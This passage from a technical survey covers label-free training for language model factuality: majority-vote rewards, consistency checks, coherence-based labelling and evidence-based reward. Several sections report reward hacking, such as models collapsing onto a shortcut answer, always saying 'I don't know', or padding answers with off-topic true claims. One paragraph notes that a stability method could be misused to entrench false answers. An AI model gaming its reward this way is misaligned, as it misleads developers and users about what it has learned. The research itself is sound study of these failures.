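Rewarding the model for varied answers can prevent lock-in. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, show that the effect depends on the strength of this incentive. The model always ends up with one dominant answer if the incentive is below a lower limit, and always keeps its probability spread over many answers if it is above an upper limit. Between the limits, the result depends on the starting point, and the incentive needed to prevent lock-in is smallest early on, before any answer dominates.

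The paper gives a threshold of $1/\log(G-1)$ for the coefficient $c$ of a bonus on rare answers, where $G$ is the number of samples in a group. This follows if the bonus is $c$ times the negative logarithm of an answer's share of the group. Suppose all samples but one agree. A sample in the majority earns $1 + c\log\frac{G}{G-1}$, and the dissenting one earns $c\log G$. The dissenter earns more only if $c\log(G-1)$ is greater than 1. With 16 samples, $c$ must exceed about 0.37. It is better to add the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, since adding it afterwards requires a coefficient two to three times as large.

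Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike never changes their order, so it can keep the right answer among the samples but can't correct a wrong majority. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 with the bonus, the model was more likely to find the right answer at least once in 32 attempts, but less likely to give it on the first. The bonus is therefore useful if something else, such as a program that checks solutions, can pick out the right answer, but it makes results worse for a user who sees only one answer.

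#### Fixed targets and a slower teacher

A developer can also collect the majority answers once, before training, and keep them as fixed targets. Answering 0 to every question is then rewarded only where 0 was already the majority answer. But the targets don't improve as the model does. Wilson and colleagues found that targets from the frozen initial model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced far less of the true update.

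A slowly updated teacher supplies the target answers. It is a copy of the model whose parameters follow the model's with a delay. If the teacher moves 1% of the way towards the current model at each step, it takes about 70 steps to cover half the distance to a model that has stopped changing. A model that suddenly adopts a shortcut therefore gets little reward for it at first. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) includes the teacher in *Co-rewarding* among its safeguards. The delay doesn't make the targets more truthful, and a shortcut that appears gradually could still reach the teacher.

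#### Knowing when to stop

Early stopping avoids the collapse if the developer can recognise it in time. The reward is a poor guide because it keeps rising as the model collapses. But Shafayat and colleagues saw a sudden jump in both the reward and the model's distance from its starting point, and either jump could be used as a warning sign. Accuracy on a small set of questions with known answers is more reliable, but measuring it requires labels, which the method otherwise doesn't need.

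Accuracy may stop improving before there is any obvious sign of failure. When Yang, Xia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, agreement among the samples rose much faster when they rewarded majority answers than when they rewarded correct ones. Agreement soon reached its limit, and accuracy stopped improving at around step 125, without a dramatic collapse. They then gave less weight to questions whose samples contained very few different answers. Together with a vote weighted by the model's confidence, this raised the average over their three tests from 51.6% to 53.3%, while training on correct answers reached 78.7%.

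#### Better votes

Other methods try to avoid learning from bad votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards a majority answer only if it meets a strict standard of agreement, and uses negative labels to discourage other answers. This avoids amplifying noise when no answer has much support, but an error the model makes consistently meets any such standard. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to DPO, using preference pairs that change during training, and trains more cautiously on questions where the vote is less reliable. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an outside tool, because a popular false answer can otherwise gain votes in every round.

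Zhang, Yao and colleagues look at the reasoning as well as the final answer. After each step of a solution, they test whether the model assigns a higher probability to that solution's final answer than to the answers other samples reached. The reward increases with how often it does and how early it settles on that answer. In the sugar problem, the reasoning led to 68.4 grams, so a final answer of 0 should earn a low reward. But the test needs at least one sample with a different answer, so it can't be used if every sample ends in 0. Accuracy on MATH-500 was close to that of majority voting (68.2% against 67.8% for one model).

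A developer can also prepare the model better before reinforcement learning. Rahman and colleagues got Llama-3.2-3B to improve with majority votes by first training it on 43,500 mathematics problems with written-out reasoning. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions didn't work. Further pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text made the gains larger. This preparation used solutions whose final answers were correct, so the whole process still relied on outside labels.

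### What this implies for facts

Few experiments seem to reward agreement alone on factual questions. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) groups answers by meaning and rewards the model for being well calibrated, but it also rewards correctness, which requires known answers.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues trained three models on mathematics with majority votes, then tested them in other subjects. Scores on MMLU-Pro rose by 1.1 to 1.5 points. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt of the same models before this training raised their scores by 0.8 to 1.7 points. This evidence is indirect, but the training may have taught the models to use what they knew a little better. There is no sign that it added knowledge.

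The explanation for why wrong votes cancel out also gives less reason for optimism about facts. In mathematics, a method that solves one problem often helps with others, so the true contributions share a direction. Learning the year of a treaty doesn't help anyone recall a birthday. If $\rho_g$ and $\rho_e$ are both zero, the formula for misdirection reduces to

$$R = \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}$$

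and the batch size drops out. With a wrong majority on 30% of questions and errors of typical size, $R$ is 0.55 and the angle is about 29° in a batch of any size. Other questions would also do little to correct a wrong vote, which brings back the single-question argument. Nobody appears to have measured $\rho_g$ for factual questions. It is probably above zero, since habits such as reading the question carefully help with many facts.

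Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to do worst where many people share a misconception. The effects of training on a few myths about different subjects might still cancel out, since they need not push the model in the same direction. The errors are more dangerous when they share a cause, such as a tendency to prefer the most familiar answer to the most accurate one. Rewarding that tendency on a hundred questions about popular myths would strengthen it on all of them, and probably on questions outside the training set.

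Rewarding agreement can make inconsistent errors consistent. If a model spreads its guesses for someone's birthday over hundreds of dates, the most common answer among 16 samples may be a date that two of them happen to share. Training rewards those two samples, and over many rounds the model can learn to give that date consistently, much as it could under right-or-wrong grading. An agreement filter then can't detect the error.

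In the earlier invented example of 1,000 questions, requiring ten matching samples cut the error rate from 30% to 15%. If training made the model always give its current answer to each question, all 1,000 answers would pass this filter and the error rate would return to 30%. A developer who wants to keep such a filter should compute the scores with a copy of the model from before the training.

The equivalent of answering 0 on factual questions is "I don't know", which is a plausible reply to any of them. A model that always gives it earns the full majority-vote reward. Giving refusals no reward would remove this shortcut but encourage guessing. Giving them a small fixed reward $a$ works better in principle. If the other samples match an answer with probability $q$, guessing earns a higher expected reward than declining only when $q$ is greater than $a$. But $q$ measures agreement rather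 than truth and rises during training, so the model would gradually stop declining even if it had learned nothing.

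## Checking and training across related questions

A model that repeats a false answer in every sample may still contradict it when someone asks a different question about the same fact. Models learn from text by many writers, so a model can learn a person's wrong birth year from some pages and their correct age from others, and pretraining doesn't force the two to be consistent. Repeated sampling can't reveal this conflict because every sample answers the same question about the birth year.

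### Three stable answers that cannot all be true

Suppose someone asks a model three questions about an invented poet, ten times each and in separate conversations:

| Question | Answer in all ten samples |
|---|---|
| In what year was she born? | 1871 |
| In what year did she die? | 1930 |
| How old was she when she died? | 62 |

Every answer has a semantic entropy of zero and passes any agreement filter. But a person born in 1871 who died in 1930 lived to 58 or 59, so at least one answer is false. As with the committee's votes, any two of the answers can both be true, so a pairwise check would miss the contradiction.

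The conflict doesn't show which answer is wrong. A birth year of 1867 or 1868 would remove it, and so would a death in 1933 or 1934, or an age of 58 or 59. More questions can help narrow it down. If the model also says that she was 22 when her first book came out in 1890, that implies she was born in 1867 or 1868, so the birth year of 1871 is the answer most likely to be wrong.

This only works if the model recalls each answer separately. A model that reasons in writing may work out her age by subtracting 1871 from 1930 and answer 59. Its answers are then consistent, but the false birth year has led to a false age.

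Related questions can also cause false alarms. A model that tends to agree with whatever it is asked will say "yes" both to "Was she born before 1870?" and to "Was she born in 1870 or later?", which reflects a habit of agreeing more than a gap in its knowledge. Reversed questions can also mislead, because models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", a problem known as the reversal curse. A model may know who wrote a book but be unable to name the book when given the author, and this is not a contradiction.

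### Rewording the question, or cross-examining the model

A paraphrase is the simplest related question. SAC3, a method Zhang, Li and colleagues published in 2023, has a language model reword the question several times, samples answers to each version, and puts the same questions to a second model. The score reflects how often the new answers conflict with the original one. SAC3 compares each question together with its answer, because "yes" to "Is 7 smaller than 9?" agrees with "no" to "Is 7 at least 9?"

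Rewording a question catches errors that depend on the wording. It does little to catch a myth, which a model will repeat however the question is worded. Comparing its answers with a second model's is more useful for myths, since two models often make different self-consistent errors.

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) took a different approach, modelled on the cross-examination of a witness. One model, the examiner, questions another about a claim it has made, follows up on the replies, and then decides whether the claim is true. The same model can play both parts. For a claim that Vikings wore horned helmets in battle, a good examiner would ask whether archaeologists have ever found such a helmet from the Viking age, and a model that repeats the myth may well answer "no". But the examiner has to produce that question and then detect the conflict, and the tests on long documents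 showed that detecting contradictions is unreliable.

### Comparing an answer with the model's own verdict

A developer can also ask a model whether the answer it just gave is true. Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, treat this verdict as an answer that could also be wrong. Their method, LaaB, uses the rule that a "yes" verdict means the answer and the verdict are either both right or both wrong, while a "no" means exactly one of them is right.

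The rule alone can't detect an error. In the paper's example, a model gives San Diego as the site of a 2025 conference and then confirms it, so the two statements agree but are both wrong. LaaB therefore adds two detectors that read the model's internal signals, such as its hidden states. One estimates whether the answer is right, and the other estimates whether the model's verdict on it is right. Both learn from labelled examples, with a penalty when their estimates break the rule.

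Suppose the answer detector gives a 30% chance that an answer is false. The model's verdict is "no", and the verdict detector gives an 80% chance that this verdict is right. By the rule, the answer has an 80% chance of being false. Training penalises the gap between 30% and 80%, and corrects more strongly whichever detector gave the true label a lower probability. After training, only the answer detector is needed, so checking an answer takes no extra call to the model.

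The table gives averages over four question sets. Macro-F1 is the mean of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong answers and one for finding right ones.

| Model | Its own verdict | SelfCheckGPT | Hidden-state detector | The same with LaaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.2 | 70.1 | 73.9 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.1 | 66.6 | 72.8 | 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 69.4 | 68.5 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.3 | 66.1 | 73.9 | 74.8 |

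LaaB added between 0.9 and 1.5 points, so most of the detection comes from the hidden states and the labels. The gain was larger on unfamiliar questions. LaaB raised the average from 65.8 to 69.0 when Mi and colleagues trained the detector for Llama 3.1 8B on three question sets and tested it on the fourth. The verdict may help there by making the detector less dependent on quirks of one question set.

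These figures combine all kinds of error, so they don't measure how many self-consistent errors LaaB catches. Mi and colleagues also note that forcing a "yes" or "no" adds noise when the model would otherwise have said "I don't know", and that outside users can't apply the method because it needs access to the model's internals.

### Whether a belief survives related context

A model that gives the same answer in every sample may still change it when the prompt contains other material. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. One question asked which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. The model always named Marcelo Viana until the prompt showed other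 agents agreeing on Jacob Palis.

Xu and colleagues suspected that a fact is more stable if the model also knows the facts around it. They built a set of 2,000 facts from science, the arts, the social sciences and sport, each with about eight neighbouring questions on prerequisites, consequences and related themes. The score for a fact is

$$S = \hat p(q^*)\,\prod_{i=1}^{m}\hat p(q_i)^{1/m}$$

where $\hat p(q^*)$ is the share of samples that answer the main question correctly and $\hat p(q_i)$ is the same share for neighbour $i$ of $m$. If a model always gets the main question right and its three neighbours right in 100%, 90% and 40% of samples, the score is the cube root of 0.36, or 0.71.

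They then took only the facts on which a model was perfectly consistent and correct, and compared the 35% with the highest scores with the 35% with the lowest. The table shows how much accuracy each group lost when the prompt included remarks from misleading peers.

| Model | High-scoring facts | Low-scoring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% |
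| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

In every model, facts with well-known neighbours held up better than facts with lesser-known ones, although repeated sampling had shown the model to be equally certain of both. The gap had no clear trend with model size across Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Asking the model to reconsider its answer in a second turn usually helped, and cut the loss on Qwen3's low-scoring facts from 28.8% to 16.0%. Step-by-step reasoning sometimes made the loss worse.

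The losses in the table are much smaller than the fall to 33.8%, so the first experiment probably used much stronger interference. A more important limit is that the comparison included only facts the model had right, and scoring the neighbours requires known answers. The results show which true beliefs are fragile, but not whether false beliefs have weaker neighbourhoods, and a popular myth may have a strong one.

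Xu and colleagues also trained for this kind of stability. They took 100 facts that Qwen2.5 32B had got wrong, taught them to the model, then trained it to give the same answers when the prompt also contained related or irrelevant text. A frozen copy of the model, which was given only the question, supplied the target probabilities. Accuracy on the new facts was 93.0%, about the same as with ordinary training on reworded questions (92.4%), but accuracy under misleading context was 60.6%, compared with 30.9% for ordinary training.

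This training copies the frozen model's answers, right or wrong. Here the researchers had supplied the correct answers. If the target were a false answer, the same procedure would produce a model that keeps giving that answer when a user presents contrary evidence. The paper acknowledges that someone could misuse the method this way.

### Adding consistency to a training objective

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for consistency across related questions as a general goal. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can't penalise a conflict between two answers. Pres, Li and colleagues propose a function $\phi$ that scores a whole group of questions $x_1,\dots,x_n$ together with the model's answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$. In the simplest version, $\phi$ is 0 if the answers are related as they should be and −1 otherwise. For example, answers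 to paraphrases should mean the same, and answers to a statement and its negation should be opposites.

As with majority-vote rewards, a model could satisfy many such rules by answering "I don't know" to everything. Pres and colleagues therefore add $\phi$ to an ordinary training objective $J$:

$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,\,y_1,\dots,y_n)\big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. Two alternatives are to allow only models that satisfy the rule, or to find the closest set of answer probabilities that satisfies it and pull the model towards that set.

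To see what each term does, suppose the invented poet was really born in 1867, the other two answers are right, and $J$ counts correct answers.

| What the model does | Correct answers | $\phi$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all three answers | 2 | −1 | $2-\lambda$ |
| Corrects the birth year | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Changes her age to 59 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Declines all three questions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Correcting the birth year always scores best, but only because $J$ includes the right answers to these questions. If $J$ covers other questions instead, the last three rows all score the same, and training will tend to make whichever change is easiest for the model. That change may replace a true answer, if the true answer is easier to change than the false one. If $\lambda$ is greater than 1, changing her age to 59 scores better than leaving the contradiction in place, even when $J$ includes the right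 answers to these questions.

Pres and colleagues expect the objection that this merely moves the difficulty from finding the right answers to writing the right $\phi$. They reply that judging whether two answers are consistent is much easier than producing consistent answers, and that current language models can do the judging. Their reply is plausible for paraphrases and dates, but less so for longer texts, where models report many contradictions that aren't there. The paper contains no experiments and leaves open when consistency training makes a model more robust and when it makes the model too rigid.

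### Training on endorsed answers and on consequences

Generator–validator training, which Li, Shrivastava and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this idea to a model's answers and its verdicts on them. The model answers a set of questions, then judges each answer in a separate prompt. The developer keeps the cases where answer and verdict agree and fine-tunes the model on them.

The invented set of 1,000 questions from earlier has 700 right answers, 200 inconsistent errors and 100 self-consistent ones. Suppose such a filter keeps 90% of the right answers, 40% of the inconsistent errors and 90% of the self-consistent errors. The training set then has 630 right answers and 170 wrong ones. The error rate falls from 30% to 21%, but the share of errors that are self-consistent rises from 33% to 53%.

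*Deductive Closure Training* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) uses consequences instead of verdicts:

1. Start with a statement, either from a trusted source or from the model itself.
2. Have the model write further statements that follow from it or contradict it.
3. Have the model estimate the probability that each statement is true.
4. Of all the ways to mark the statements true or false without a contradiction, choose the most probable.
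5. Fine-tune the model on the result.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to "she was born in 1871", and 0.8 each to "she died in 1930 aged 62" and "she was 22 in 1890". The last two are consistent with each other, but neither is consistent with the first. Multiplying the probabilities gives $0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.036$ for accepting only the first statement and $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.064$ for accepting only the other two. The second combination is more probable, so training on it corrects an error that the model was 90% sure of.

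If the model gave those two statements a probability of only 0.6 each, accepting the false birth year would score 0.144 and rejecting it 0.036. Training would then teach the model to reject two true statements. Multiplying the probabilities also treats each judgement as independent evidence. If the model derived several consequences from the same false date, each would count as separate evidence for that date.

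A trusted starting statement avoids this, because the developer can fix it as true and use the method to spread that outside knowledge through the model's other beliefs. Pres and colleagues give this use as their example of factual consistency, where a model that learns a new fact should also start rejecting the statements that the fact rules out.

### Searching for a coherent set of labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, applied the same idea to thousands of examples at once. They wanted to train a model to tell good answers from bad ones without telling it which were which. Their method searches for the set of true-or-false labels that fits together best according to a pretrained model. The score of a set is

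$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}) \;-\; I$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how well the model predicts each label $y_i$ when the prompt shows the other examples with their labels. $I$ is the number of logical conflicts, such as two different answers to one maths problem both being marked true. The weight $\alpha$ usually starts at 50.

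There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so the search builds one up:

1. Label a few examples at random, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. Resolve any conflict by trying the consistent combinations of labels and keeping the best.
4. Accept the change if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$ by some amount $d$, accept it with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ falls as the search goes on.

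Accepting some bad changes early keeps the search from getting stuck. With the paper's settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start and about a 1% chance after 2,500 steps. Starting from eight wrong labels reduced the final accuracy only moderately.

The table compares Llama 3.1 models fine-tuned on different labels. Wen and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter version for mathematics and the 70-billion-parameter version for the rest. Each of the three standard benchmarks had 2,000 to 2,600 training examples.

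| Task | Correct labels | GPT-4o's labels | Labels from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution right? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Did a man or a woman write this? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| Which reply is better? (Alpaca) | 65.5% (one person's labels) | 65.2% | 68.0% |

The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant to facts. Agreement scores do badly on popular misconceptions, but here a model trained without labels learned to recognise them almost as well as one trained on the correct answers. A probable reason is that many web pages debunk myths, so a pretrained model can tell a myth from a correction when given many examples together, even if it repeats the myth when asked directly. However, the model only had to judge answers written by someone else, which is easier than producing true ones.

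Wen and colleagues also randomly corrupted a set of correct labels until they were only as accurate as the labels from the search. Training on the search labels worked better, evidently because their mistakes fit the model's understanding of the task and so interfere less with what it has already learned.

#### Training a reward model

Preference judgements can be used to train a reward model, which scores answers in reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 statements of the form "output A is more helpful, harmless and honest than output B", using a version of the search adapted to long texts. They fine-tuned a reward model on these labels and used it to train a chat assistant. For comparison, they trained a second assistant with a reward model built on the human labels that Anthropic uses in production.

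The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. This shows that the method works at the scale of a commercial model, but not that it makes such a model more truthful, because the scores came from another reward model and measured the overall quality of replies.

### When the coherent answer is false

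Coherence favours the truth because true statements never contradict each other, while a false one usually conflicts with something unless other answers change to fit it. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, found evidence of this using a Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters as the judge. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard maths problems, and also wrong solutions designed to convince. When the judge scored solutions individually, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. But the honest solutions to related problems made each other more predictable, and a score based on that distinguished the two groups.

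A myth is different from a lie made up for one question, because its supporting details come with it. The mathematics in the same paper shows how much this matters. Qiu and colleagues prove that if a developer has $N$ labelled examples and chooses the answers that best balance accuracy on them against coherence, then with probability $1-\delta$

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; 1-\sqrt{\frac{2G+2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad G = 2b+\log_2 e$$

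Here $b$ is the number of bits needed to write down all the correct answers in a code based on the pretrained model's probabilities. A correct answer to which the model gives 99% adds about 0.015 bits. If the model gives 99% to a myth and only 1% to the correct answer, that answer adds 6.6 bits, as much as about 460 correct answers at 99%. The guarantee is strong when the model already gives the correct answers high probability, and it becomes worthless as the number of false answers with high probability grows.

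The theorem also relies on labelled examples. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that coherence alone works about as well, and give a heuristic argument for this. In a small test without labels, coherence optimisation raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B on school maths from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but a developer without labels couldn't identify that round. In early runs the model sometimes settled on answers that were coherent but mostly wrong, so the researchers drew half of each new set of samples from the original model.

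#### Distinctions the model does not draw, or draws too readily

Wen and colleagues demonstrated one limit of their method, which is that it can only bring out concepts that are salient to the model. They invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and ran the search on pairs of poems. It did no better than chance, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem depends on mentioning the sun.

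The opposite case is more dangerous for factual training, because the model may draw some other distinction more readily than the one between true and false. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using several methods that need no labels for the task. They replaced Wen and colleagues' search with a related method that needs less compute, which labels examples, puts those labels into the prompt and labels again. In a follow-up to Wen and colleagues' paper, this method had produced labels about as accurate as those from the search.

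One experiment used pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of them at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The character's opinion was evidently a stronger signal to the model than punctuation or tense.

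Another experiment used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. Even with a prompt about whether each statement was factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Those labels are consistent with one another, so a developer with no correct labels to compare them against would not notice the problem.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with statements of political values, which are neither true nor false. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and uncertain scores to the politics. All the methods gave about equally confident scores to both, so the scores could not be used to decide when to abstain.

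Wen and colleagues concede part of this. They write that people still have to state the principles a model should follow and check that it interprets them as intended. Their answer is reasonable for helpfulness, where a person can read some of the model's replies and see whether the labels make sense, but it helps less when the people checking share a false belief. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues used Wen and colleagues' datasets in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, the follow-up post that introduced the simpler method. They warn that these techniques may fail where consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong.

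The follow-up also found that labels from the model worked about as well as correct labels with 2,000 training examples, but correct labels worked better with about 30,000. This is probably because a small training set mainly brings out what a model already knows, while a large one can also teach it something new, but only if the labels come from outside the model.

Canavan and colleagues tried to fix the problem by combining the search for coherence with correct labels for a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers. They also tried pooling many label-free detectors, hoping some would detect truth. Both methods helped in some tests, but not reliably.

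## Training on outside evidence, alone or with agreement

The main alternative to agreement is to check a model's claims against outside sources and train on the result. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, a model's biographies improved more when the training pairs were ranked by checking them against Wikipedia than when they were ranked by agreement. Outside evidence can also expose a false answer that the model gives in every sample. However, every claim requires a search, and the checking program makes mistakes.

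### Checking claims against sources

Most systems of this kind resemble VeriScore, a tool that Song and colleagues released in 2024:

1. A language model extracts the checkable claims from an answer.
2. A search engine returns up to ten web results for each claim.
3. Another model, the verifier, decides whether the results support the claim.
4. A program divides the number of supported claims by the total. This share is the answer's factual precision.

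The original program takes about two minutes to check an answer, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by processing all of an answer's claims at once, but they needed 32 GPUs for the checking alone. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) avoids live searches by collecting documents beforehand and giving the verifier four short passages per claim. Using agreement can also take a lot of computation, since Tian and colleagues' recipe can need thousands of short answers per prompt.

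*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors of the verifier, VeriScore, by having two people label 300 claims it had judged. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. At these rates, a measured precision of 35% would mean a true precision of about 57%.

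VeriScore gives a true claim the same label as a false one if the search finds no support for it, so its scores depend heavily on the source searched. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web search had supported.

Such errors harm training most when they follow a pattern. If searches rarely find sources on little-known people, the reward discourages true claims about all of them, and a larger batch won't average out this bias. A search can also return pages that repeat a myth, and then the evidence and the model's samples may support the same false claim.

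One precaution is to use several verifiers and discard the pairs on which they disagree. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) did this with an entailment model and a similarity measure, and the summaries became more faithful to their source documents. This precaution doesn't help with errors that the verifiers share.

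### Why evidence should rank answers, not write them

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that training Llama-2 7B on answers written with the help of a search tool made the model less accurate. The table gives the FActScore results for biographies.

| Training | Precision | Correct / wrong facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| None, with retrieved text in the prompt | 55.4% | 18.6 / 15.9 |
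| Fine-tuning on the model's own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| Fine-tuning on biographies written with retrieved text | 35.7% | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO preferring biographies written with retrieved text | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

The biographies written with retrieved text were the most accurate, but training the model to prefer them produced the worst results. According to Lin and colleagues, this is because these texts contain facts the model never learned, so training on them teaches it to make claims it has no basis for. It is safer to use the evidence to rank answers the model generated without retrieved text. Evidence-based training therefore mostly selects among answers the model can already produce, as agreement training does.

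Lin and colleagues then applied this to Llama-2 70B as a general assistant. They built one set of preference pairs for helpfulness and another for factual precision, and used the second only for prompts that call for facts. Precision on biographies was 47.9%, up from 42.3% with ordinary DPO. On general prompts, a GPT-4 judge preferred the new model's replies to those of the ordinary DPO model 51.2% of the time. Training on the factual pairs alone lowered that win rate to 40.8%.

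When Amatya and colleagues retrained these models, precision rose by 2.6 points instead of 5.6, and the win rate was 37.7%. They had to replace the original reward models, which are not public, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the method.

### Training on individual sentences

Ordinary DPO raises the probability of everything in the preferred answer, including its false sentences. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, avoid this by having an annotator model label each sentence. The loss then includes only the true sentences of the preferred answer and the false sentences of the rejected one:

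$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{true}(y_w)} \log \rho(s) \;-\; \beta \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{false}(y_l)} \log \rho(s)\right)$$

Here $\rho(s)$ is the ratio from the DPO loss for a single sentence $s$.

Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 8,000 questions and tested it on topics outside the training set. The share of true sentences rose from 49.2% to 77.5% with the mask and to 68.4% without it. These figures may be too favourable, because they came from the same annotator that labelled the training sentences. FActScore, which was not used in training, rose less on the same test, from 19.4% to 25.6% with the mask and to 23.4% without it.

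On biographies, precision rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. Wrong facts per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. The model can't have learned about the people in this test from the training questions, so it had probably learned to leave out doubtful claims.

Gu and colleagues also tried giving the model a reference document when it wrote the preferred answers. The share of true sentences fell to 39.4%, lower than the untrained model's, which supports Lin and colleagues' warning.

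### Correcting pairs that prefer the false answer

Many developers already have preference pairs that people or models ranked for overall quality. In some pairs, a confident error ranks above a correct answer. For example, an elaborate answer that names Sydney as Australia's capital might rank above a plain "Canberra". *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (January 2026) uses GPT-4o mini to label each answer as factual or not, then swaps the preferred and rejected answers in any pair where only the rejected one is factual.

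It also gives extra weight to pairs that contain one factual and one false answer. If $m$ is the logarithm of $\rho(y_w)/\rho(y_l)$, the loss for these pairs is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda)\big)$$

with $\lambda = 100$ in the main experiments. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised $m$ to 50. An ordinary pair then has less than 1% of its maximum influence on the model, while a pair with the extra term still has 99%.

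Ordinary DPO on the uncorrected pairs raised the hallucination rate of Qwen2 7B from 18.2% to 23.8%, while the corrected version lowered it to 8.2%. The rate for Qwen3 8B fell from 42.4% to 30.2% with ordinary DPO and to 8.4% with the corrected version. But the rate for Gemma 2 2B rose from 9.8% to 11.6%.

GPT-4o mini both labelled the training data and scored these results, so the models may partly have learned to produce answers that it rates highly. A multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA gives better evidence because its answers are fixed. Qwen2.5 14B improved from 50.0% to 58.5% on that version, while ordinary DPO reduced its score to 47.2%.

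### Preventing short and off-topic answers

Chen and colleagues first trained with DPO, pairing answers of similar length so that the model wouldn't learn to write shorter ones. The answers stayed detailed, but a GPT-4o judge preferred them to the untrained model's answers only 37.8% of the time.

They then switched to reinforcement learning with a reward that has three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, b$$

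$F$ is the number of supported claims, and $T$ is the total number of claims. The first term measures precision, and the second rewards detail. In the third, $b$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise.

The 1 in the first denominator already discourages very short answers. An answer with a single true claim scores 0.5, while one with 29 true claims out of 30 scores 0.94. The table shows what the other terms added for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over six test sets.

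| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| DPO on pairs of similar length | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Reward for precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and the judge's preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the best factual scores and the lowest win rate, because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. Adding the judge's preference to the reward largely fixed this but lowered precision somewhat.

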